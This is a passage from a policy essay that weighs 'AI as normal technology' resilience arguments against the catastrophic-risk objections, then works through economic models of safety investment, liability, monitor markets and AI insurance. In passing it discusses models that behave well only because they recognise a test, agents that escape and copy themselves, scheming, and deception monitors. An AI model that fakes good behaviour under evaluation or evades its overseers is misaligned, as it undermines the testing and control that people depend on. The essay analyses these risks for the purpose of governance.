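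### Resilience to more than one future

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as their general policy. Resilience is the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which includes making a shock less likely to cause damage and limiting the damage when it does. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to restrict who can have powerful AI.

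Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because they don't expect experts to agree about the future. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but they say that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor known rules to work from. They also doubt that governments can compromise between the two main views of the future. Keeping AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and let one flaw affect everyone. Spreading AI widely would reduce those dangers but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They conclude that governments should start with measures that help in either case, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better technical expertise in government and stronger defences against known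 threats.

Not everything they call resilience meets this standard. They also cautiously recommend promoting competition through open models, and concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation favours their own forecast. The rest of the case doesn't depend on it, and others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience as part of national competition, because damaging incidents may become persistent and a country keeps only the benefits left after the damage.

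Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements could settle which. A 10% forecast of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects events that nobody can yet know. They doubt the danger of misalignment because organisations give a system important powers only after it has proved itself in less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be given such powers. If a misaligned system did get through, hardened infrastructure and good computer security would work against it as they do against criminals.

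### How Khosla and Newport differ

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, also compared AI catastrophe to an asteroid. He told a conference in December 2023 that the risk of sentient AI killing humanity exists but is about as large as that of an asteroid destroying us (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). He considered China a far greater danger and called the AI risk "sort of not worthy of a conversation". But astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by measuring it again rather than dismissing it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly treat "speculative" as a reason to investigate, and want governments to fund research into AI risks.

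Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic don't know how to build a superintelligence but do damage by trying. He blames this ambition for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He wants outside intervention because he doubts that the labs will reform themselves.

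Newport's argument depends much more on the technology's limits than Narayanan and Kapoor's does. One of his readers replied that leading models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Such progress challenges Newport's claim that many key innovations are still missing. It is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their forecast of slow effects assumes capabilities may keep advancing rapidly. Newport also proposes a different remedy. He wants the labs to experiment more safely, which would be an upstream defence.

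All three views can support the complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from other problems. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that the language of rogue minds misdirects public concern, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found no such distraction in survey experiments. Even if talk of catastrophe did distract the public, that wouldn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

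### Where learning from experience may fail

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their confidence on history. Factories, meatpackers, steamboat owners and airlines competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the costs. But regulators could learn from fires and crashes because each one left most of society able to investigate it, which might not be true of an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) objected that many proposed rules "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities" of building powerful AI safely. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

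Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They admit that a careless company's bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company had also destroyed civilisation, and they propose preventing any company from becoming so powerful. They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, which they think normal testing would catch. Testing would catch the clumsy paperclip robot, but not necessarily a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. They call such deception an engineering problem and note that evaluators already look for it, but evaluators could still fail to solve it in time.

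A second objection is that relying on downstream defences means assuming that attackers have limited ability. Suppose a group planning a biological attack has a 50% chance of finding usable instructions, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 20% chance of growing the pathogen and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. If a chatbot guarantees usable instructions, the chance doubles to 2%, and screening that halves the group's chance of getting materials brings it back to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of case in mind when they say that the later steps are the hard ones. Now suppose a more capable model also helps with the laboratory work and the release, doubling the group's chances at both. The total rises to 8%, and the same screening reduces it only to 4%, so screening is still well worth having but no longer offsets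 the risk the AI added.

The third objection is that evidence of loss of control now exists. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* recounts the July 2026 intrusion, which happened before any customer had decided to trust the models. The argument from gradual adoption doesn't account for that. But the intrusion was a near-term harm and doesn't prove that a catastrophe will follow.

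*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right. If attackers are about to become much more capable, defenders need powerful AI even more.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

Kapoor and Narayanan gave their most direct answer in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, after the journalist Derek Thompson had taken up their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepted that AI was changing the economy slowly but not that its dangers were normal. He thought that abilities which surprise even a model's developers might justify extraordinary government action, including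 bans on selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Slow adoption, the part of their theory that has persuaded the most people, therefore offers no protection against misuse, and safety depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

They think it can help defenders more than attackers, and they cite the history of automated bug-finding as evidence. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. These tools find flaws on a scale no human can match, yet they mainly strengthened defence, because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. According to the May essay, such changes were still painful. When the first internet worms appeared, attackers had a large advantage for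 a time, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. Most of those that Anthropic has disclosed in open-source software have no known patch, and an attacker with a similar model needs just one. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted red-teaming for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and they say that governments have so far done little. The organizations that most need downstream products often can't afford them, so the plan depends on public money and administrative skill that may not appear.

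They still oppose nonproliferation. They argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay proliferation by a few months at most, and governments that want a longer delay will have to keep tightening them. They had little objection to a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release. The order, issued in June, disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. On this point, at least, their warning about escalation looks correct.

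Their other concession concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they said their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was saying openly that the framework holds "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will look for early signs of it. They now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, in which resilience "must become central".

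The early signs are mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough to use computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Both results can be right, because writing a good paper takes more than choosing experiments, but the second makes it harder to treat the exception as remote. If the framework holds only until such a break, governments need to know promptly when one happens. The first evidence will probably be inside the labs, which makes upstream testing more important to Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy than their emphasis on downstream defence suggests.

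### How rules create buyers for safety products

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to prevent many accidents by itself, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They are less hopeful about products like social media, whose harms are hard to trace to the company responsible. They want regulation in those cases, which is compatible with their opposition to extraordinary intervention. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that their argument against such intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

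The kinds of regulation Kapoor and Narayanan list correspond closely to products. Rules about process require audits and inspections, liability gives companies a reason to buy insurance, and labelling rules require someone to certify the label. Products also make rules easier to pass, as BlueDot pointed out. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, a present-day, downstream measure that directly addresses mass death. A supplier that screens its orders pays for the software and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage and make every supplier a buyer of the software. Without affordable software, the same law might force small suppliers to close, and legislators would hesitate to pass it.

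A rule built around existing products may require no more than those products can already do. If a law accepts any filter as proof of safety, companies will buy the cheapest one, and its makers will have little reason to improve it. Such a law could entrench an ineffective measure, as Bengio and colleagues fear.

In November 2024 Britain's technology department, DSIT, published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, which surveys the country's AI assurance market and sets out a plan to increase both demand and supply. The government aims to reduce risks and encourage adoption by "maximising the growth" of that market. This may well help a hospital or employer that wants to know whether an AI system is reliable. But market growth, like the spending forecasts, doesn't show whether the dangers being reduced are small or large, and the plan mainly addresses near-term harm.

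California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor had called rather arbitrary. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, including those from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state.

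The law creates only weak demand for outside testing. A large developer must disclose how much it used independent evaluators, but it doesn't have to hire any. Some will presumably hire one to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing that they used none. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, so reputation probably matters more than the fine.

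The quality of evaluators became a subject of national dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

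These two provisions affect each other. To persuade a court that a catastrophe is imminent, the government would need strong evidence, and much of the evidence about an unreleased model comes from the people who test it. If developers can choose and pay their testers, a lax firm may win business by finding little, and its clean report could then weaken the government's case. Licensing testers would let a regulator exclude such a firm. But few organisations can test frontier models well, and a slow or badly designed licence could keep out new ones or favour those with political connections. Narayanan and Kapoor support auditing and independent red-teaming but oppose licences for models, which doesn't settle whether evaluators should be licensed. A middle course would be to let anyone test but have someone other than the developer choose and pay the tester.

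The bill addresses serious risk, but its power to block a model would be hard to use until the danger was almost certain. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. If the final version displaced California's law, a federal power that applies only when a catastrophe is close could replace developers' duty to disclose catastrophic risks early.

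## Economic models of how much safety a firm will buy

California's law requires large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks but lets them decide how much to spend on reducing those risks. Economists have modeled such decisions, mostly for computer security and industrial accidents. Their models usually assume that a firm buys safety to protect its own profits. Such a firm can take sensible care against ordinary losses and still spend very little on preventing a catastrophe.

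### The Gordon–Loeb model and the 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. If the firm adds no further protection, its expected loss is the product of three numbers: the probability *t* of an attack, the probability *v* that an attack succeeds, and the amount λ that the firm loses if it does. For example, if there is a 50% chance of an attack this year, a 10% chance that it succeeds, and a successful attack would cost the firm $50 million, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $2.5 million.

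The firm chooses how much to spend on extra security, *z*. After that spending, an attack succeeds with probability *S*(*z*, *v*). If *L* stands for *t* × λ, the firm's net gain is

(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*,

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost. The gain is largest when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Any further dollar would save less than it cost, so the firm stops there and accepts the remaining risk.

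Where that point lies depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before, and that enough money can bring the probability of a breach as close to zero as the firm likes. They also assume that there is only one threat, that the firm's spending doesn't affect how often people attack, that extra security has no fixed costs, and that the firm is risk-neutral, so it regards a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad.

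Under these assumptions, they study two families of formulas for *S*. The first is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. When β is 1, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is (√*u* − 1)/*u*, where *u* = α*vL*. This share peaks at a quarter when *u* is 4. Higher values of β allow a larger share, but never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%.

In the second family, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), and each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. The ceiling on spending is again 1/*e* of the expected loss. A firm at that ceiling with an expected loss of $1 million would spend $368,000 and reduce the expected loss to $368,000, leaving it $264,000 better off.

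The 37% figure is a maximum. The best amount is often much lower, and it can be zero even for a very vulnerable firm. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples from the second family, the firm should spend nothing if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of succeeding, because the information is already fairly safe, or more than about a 70% chance, because the available protection would barely help. A company that is convinced of a danger may therefore have good reason to buy nothing unless it also believes that the product works.

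In 2007 the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Gordon and Loeb worked, presented the ceiling as a general rule, saying that spending more than 37% of the expected loss was "generally uneconomical". But Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* had already constructed cases that satisfy all the original assumptions and justify spending close to 50%. In the limiting case, removing the vulnerability completely would cost as much as the whole expected loss. The firm does best to spend half that sum, which removes three quarters of the risk. Without a technical requirement about the smoothness of the formula, the share can approach 100%. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes any real vulnerability. The 37% rule is thus a useful benchmark, but the only ceiling that holds in general is the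 expected loss itself.

Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for public assets or other cases where the loss could be catastrophic. Few people are risk-neutral about losses that large, and a risk-averse decision-maker would spend more than the amount that is optimal in the model.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

A more basic problem with using λ for catastrophic risk is that it includes only the firm's own losses. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the behaviour of people who could cause more damage than they could pay for, whom lawyers call "judgment proof". A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, since no court can collect the rest.

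In Shavell's model, the socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *ℓ*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that care, and *ℓ* the harm. A risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *ℓ* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead, so it takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

Two invented cases show how large the difference can be. In the first, an ordinary data breach has a 5% chance of happening each year and costs a firm $50 million. The firm pays for all the damage, so its loss equals society's. In the second, a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and costs society $1 trillion. It would bankrupt the $10 billion firm that caused it.

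| Illustrative case | Yearly probability | Loss counted | Expected yearly loss | Ceiling at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach, for the firm and society | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $0.92 million |
| Disaster, for the firm | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $3.7 million |
| Disaster, for society | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $368 million |

The ceilings for the disaster apply the Gordon–Loeb rule to a case that Gordon and Loeb excluded, so they are useful mainly for comparison. The firm's ceiling is 1% of society's. Suppose that a safety programme costing $50 million a year would halve the probability of the disaster. It would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the firm only $5 million, so a firm that cared only about its own losses would not buy it. The same firm would pay $500,000 for a filter that prevented most data breaches.

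The example also shows that a selfish firm will respond to warnings that a catastrophe is likely, but not to warnings that it would be even larger. If the directors learn that the disaster would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, their expected loss is still $10 million, because the firm is bankrupt either way. If they learn that the disaster is ten times as likely as they thought, their expected loss rises to $100 million and their ceiling to $37 million.

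Shavell argues that judgment-proof firms not only take too little care but also take up too many dangerous activities. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. It might have chosen another kind of plant if it had to account for the full risk. The equivalent decision in AI is whether to train or release a dangerous model at all, and a security product bought afterwards doesn't correct it.

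Shavell finds that how careful such firms are depends on the form of the law. Suppose a set of safeguards would halve the probability of the disaster in the table. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the safeguards are worth $5 million a year to it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, so the same safeguards are worth $10 million a year. AI security products could make a negligence rule easier to apply, because a court can more easily call a firm careless for omitting a safeguard that its competitors use. But no firm would have a legal reason to do more than the court required, and this firm would still refuse the $50 million programme.

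The other remedies have drawbacks too. Regulators can require safeguards directly, if they know which ones to require, but a firm that meets the requirements still doesn't pay for the risk it creates. Courts can make owners or parent companies pay when a subsidiary can't. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets keeps out those that could never pay, and Shavell (2005) confirms that this reduces excessive activity. But it also excludes careful firms that could easily cover the average harm they cause. If AI developers had to own $1 trillion in assets, only a few very large companies could remain in business. Compulsory insurance, which Shavell also considers, works well only if insurers can observe how careful the firm is.

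Developers do more for safety than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and most such efforts were voluntary. The people who run these companies would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and founders such as Hobbhahn say they care about more than profit. But publishing a framework is cheap, so it is weak evidence that a company would pay for an expensive safeguard.

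### Harm that falls on others

A rich company may also neglect harm to others if nobody can make it pay. In the 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software for their own protection, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using the computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Few courts would make the owner pay for such an attack, so the owner can ignore the harm without being judgment proof.

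Anderson also describes how different countries' rules about cash machine fraud affected banks. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. The size of the AI security market may therefore be a poor measure of safety, since a company that doesn't bear the losses may spend a great deal on products that protect it from blame.

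Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe AI risk as a market failure for similar reasons. They value an AI project as its expected return to the firm minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger for more risk-averse firms. Harm to others is left out unless someone deliberately adds it, so making a firm more risk-averse only increases the penalty for uncertainty about its own profits. They hope that standard disclosures, audits and similar tools can turn more of this harm into a cost for the firm. That is plausible for harms that lead to lawsuits or lost contracts, but less so for a disaster whose victims have no contract with the firm and could never collect what it owed them.

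### Model providers and their customers

Many AI products involve one company that trains a model and others that build on it, so one company's safety work can benefit another. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing firms. One example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents damage the agency's reputation but, in the basic version of the economic model, cause the provider no direct loss.

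The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for customers. A firm's cost from accidents is *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the amount of data in the provider's safety training, *k* is the amount in the firm's own, and *b* sets how costly accidents are. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's tasks. The exponent β measures how easily further training reduces accidents.

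The competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because part of what each firm gains is its rivals' loss. For example, a travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from other agencies. With five firms, a product similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give about 53% more safety training than would be best for the industry's profits. That amount is still about 3% below the best level when the benefits to consumers of buying the products are also counted. With more competitors or more similar products, it can exceed that level too.

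The provider is the one that may underinvest, because its training improves every customer's product but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If a provider that charges subscriptions can bargain for half the benefit, and ρ is 0.5, it does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, provided the firms also do some themselves.

In that situation, the underinvestment mainly wastes money. The firms make up the difference, so the finished chatbots are just as safe, but each firm has paid separately for training that the provider could have done once. If the firms do no safety training of their own, the provider's decision determines how safe all their products are. The second situation is more worrying for catastrophic risk, because a travel agency can't find out whether the underlying model is scheming.

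The effect of regulation depends on whom it covers. A minimum safety level for finished products changes nothing if the firms already meet it. A stricter one makes the products safer without reducing the provider's effort. Unless it exceeds what the firms wanted anyway, a requirement for the provider to do more training may only lead the firms to do less. The products then cost less to make safe but are no safer. Very strict rules of either kind reduce profits, and some firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which makes all of these rules look more effective than they would be in practice. In an earlier model with one provider and one firm, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak safety regulation could reduce investment, but Tsoy does not find this effect.

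In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety and profits stay the same because the provider charges higher fees. New liability can increase safety, but it also makes AI less profitable and reduces the incentive to invest in it. The effect on safety is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his more encouraging result probably doesn't extend to them. Travel agencies invest in safety because a careless agency loses customers to a careful one, but a catastrophe might leave the careful companies without customers too. Firms also bargain only over losses they expect to bear themselves, so a provider can't charge more for preventing harm to outsiders if its customers are indifferent to that harm.

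### When safer tools lead developers to take more risks

Even if a firm buys an effective product, it may use the extra safety to take more risks. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety always make AI systems safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Robert Trager, explains why they might not. In the model, companies compete to develop a technology and choose between performance and safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which helps it win. When researchers discover a cheaper way to make systems safe, a company can keep the same performance and be safer, or build something more capable and accept as much risk as before.

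A simpler calculation than theirs shows how the whole safety benefit can disappear. Suppose a company gains $1 million from each 1% increase in its model's performance, the probability of a disaster rises in proportion to performance, and a disaster would cost the company $10 billion. When that probability reaches 1%, another 1% of performance adds 0.01 percentage points to it, at an expected cost of $1 million, so the company stops there. If a new monitor then halves the probability of disaster at every level of performance, another 1% of performance adds only $500,000 in expected losses. The company therefore continues until performance has doubled and the probability of disaster is back at 1%.

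If technical limits prevent performance from rising by more than 20%, the probability falls to 0.5% × 1.2, or 0.6%. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a "performance boundary" and concludes that safety improvements always reduce risk for companies that have reached it. A reckless company already builds the most capable system it can, so a new safety tool makes it safer. A moderately cautious company has been holding back, and a small improvement in safety may lead it to build a more capable system, so only a large improvement is certain to reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that the boundary may move, because better safety can make it easier to develop new technology.

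The probability at which the company stops also depends on how much it has to lose. If the company in the example had to bear a loss of $1 trillion, it would stop at 0.01% instead of 1%. In this example, making developers responsible for more of the harm would therefore reduce the risk more than any monitor that halved the danger.

Total risk rises only if developers take on more additional risk than the tool removes. If a tool removes a fraction *s* of the danger at each level of performance, and danger grows in proportion to activity, the break-even increase in activity is *s*/(1 − *s*). A tool that halves the danger makes the world less safe only if risky activity more than doubles. For the hypothetical monitor that prevented 22.5% of the harm, the break-even increase is about 29%.

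Trager and his co-authors' model can also produce such an increase in total risk, but only if the safety improvement works at all levels of performance and the probability of winning the race depends on performance through one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and thinks the result is "highly unlikely to apply in practice." More likely, people offset some of the added safety by taking more risks, as they may with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, and occasionally they offset all of it. This can happen without competition, but competition, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation all make the effect stronger.

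Related models show how competition produces the trade-off. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two competitors can build a technology now or wait until they understand it better. The most capable version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster that harms them both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that raising the price of computing power makes AI safer in some circumstances, because developers reduce performance more than safety. Subsidies that help a weaker developer catch up can make AI less safe when safety and performance conflict strongly, because evenly matched rivals have more reason to sacrifice safety. If these models are right, whether a better monitor reduces risk may depend on how close the race is between the labs that buy it.

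*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme argument, comparing a developer to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip and lets her climb higher, so her eventual fall is worse. The argument is valid if failure is inevitable, a later failure would be worse, and the safety measure only delays it. For AI, the hardest of these assumptions to defend is that failure is inevitable. A monitor might prevent some failures permanently, and developers can learn from the small failures it records. The comparison does fit a monitor that corrects minor mistakes so quietly that users don't notice how often the agent fails and give it more power.

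### Why bad security products can drive out good ones

The models so far assume that the buyer knows what it is buying. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to explain what can happen if it doesn't. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson thinks the same process explains why bad security products tend to drive out good ones.

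AI monitors seem vulnerable to this problem. At the detection rates Apollo reports for Watcher, a customer whose agents produce ten high-severity failures a year would have, on average, less than one extra miss every two years with the Lite version, and would notice the difference only if it discovered the miss. Apollo publishes the rates for both versions, but a rival could sell a worse monitor and report a better score from an easier test. Vendors will probably compete mainly on price, speed and false alarms, which customers notice quickly, and a company that spends heavily on detecting rare deception may have trouble recovering the cost.

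The usual answer is to have an expert test the products, but Anderson found that this can reproduce the problem. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government tested the systems it intended to rely on. Under a European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid a commercial laboratory, so it could look for the one that asked the fewest questions. The threat of losing their licences was supposed to keep the laboratories honest, but Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought none had ended satisfactorily. His experience suggests that licensing AI evaluators would achieve little unless the regulator actually withdrew licences from bad ones.

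Anderson adds that the person choosing a product may not be the one who suffers when it fails. Managers often buy from a famous supplier even when they know the product is poor, because they won't be fired for it. A certificate can protect them from blame in the same way.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disagrees with Anderson about what sellers know. Akerlof's car dealers know which cars are bad, but security companies may know as little as their customers, which would make security a "Market for Silver Bullets". The post cites Forrester research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The research directly shows ignorance only among buyers, so it doesn't settle what sellers know.

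Whether requiring vendors to disclose what they know would help AI buyers probably depends on the danger. A vendor can measure how often its filter misses a credit card number, and could publish the result or promise a refund. No vendor has seen its monitor face a highly capable model that was trying to take control, so even an honest one can't say how well the monitor would perform. Disclosure would therefore help with products like the filter, but for products like the monitor somebody must first pay for the research, and buyers who can't recognise the result have little reason to fund it.

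### What the models leave unmeasured

The Gordon–Loeb formula requires an estimate of how much each additional dollar reduces the probability of harm, and nobody has that estimate for catastrophic AI risk. Turning Apollo's detection rates into a probability of disaster would require knowing how often dangerous attempts occur, how many fall within the monitor's coverage, and what a model would do after learning how the monitor works. Gordon and Loeb also hold the number of attacks fixed and leave out both attackers who adapt and risks that strike many targets together. Shared risks matter for AI because thousands of companies may depend on the same model and fail for the same reason.

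The size of risk compensation is equally uncertain. Measuring it requires knowing how much less a lab would have done with its AI models without a monitor, and labs rarely publish anything that would let outsiders work this out. The economic models also don't show how much a safety-minded founder would give up to protect strangers, or what happens when a company's security chief wants to spend more than its directors do. Gordon and Loeb mention that they did not model this last conflict.

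Spending figures can't fill these gaps. If every buyer followed the 37% rule, Gartner's forecast of $2.8 billion for 2026 would imply that buyers expected to lose at least $7.6 billion a year without the products. The forecast would not show how much harm they expected other people to suffer.

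## Insurance as a product that could price catastrophic risk

Insurance could make AI developers pay for risks that would otherwise fall on other people. If the law required a developer to insure against more damage than its own assets could cover, it would pay for that risk through annual premiums, which it might reduce by becoming safer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) takes as its model the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 in Philadelphia, a city of crowded wooden houses. The insurer, a mutual owned by its customers, improved firefighters' equipment, spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick. But house fires were frequent enough for an insurer to learn from and seldom destroyed every house at once, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen only once and affect everybody.

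### How an insurer might make AI safer

Suppose a software company wants to insure a coding agent that works on its customers' systems. To assess the risk, the insurer needs to know what the agent can reach, how much work it does, how it behaves under attack, and what has gone wrong with similar agents. It also needs to know whether the software company, the customer or the lab that built the model would have to pay if the agent deleted a customer's database. If the law is unclear, the insurer can't tell whose losses it is taking on.

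The insurer then sets a premium to cover the expected loss, its own costs and an allowance for bad years. If the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, the expected loss is $100,000. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the insurer $50,000 a year on average. The insurer can offer part of this as a discount, and the company will install the safeguard if the discount exceeds its cost. To set the discount, the insurer must measure how well the safeguard works and predict roughly what courts will award. Insurers usually rely on past claims. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, so old claims soon involve obsolete agents. They propose using test results as well.

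An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step besides a password. This takes less data than setting a discount, because the insurer only has to know that the precaution is worth requiring. The contract must describe the precaution clearly enough for a court to uphold a refusal to pay if the customer didn't take it.

The insurer has to keep checking the company after selling it a policy, because a company with insurance has less to lose from an accident and may become careless. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can make the company bear part of each loss, repeat its tests and ask for the agent's logs. The law sometimes discourages this work, because an insurer that provides serious safety services can become liable for them.

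After an accident, the insurer needs records of what the agent did and clear law on which losses count. It pays valid claims and, ideally, learns from them. In American anaesthesia, the Closed Claims Project pooled insurers' malpractice claims and used them to develop new safety measures, which also reduced premiums. AI insurers would have to share data with competitors to do the same. Trout and colleagues think governments may need to make companies disclose severe incidents and give legal protection to those that share information.

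### When insurance reduces harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when an insurer's efforts to make a firm more careful outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. The baseline is how the firm would behave under liability, market pressure and self-interest alone. If those already make the firm careful enough, an insurer has nothing to improve.

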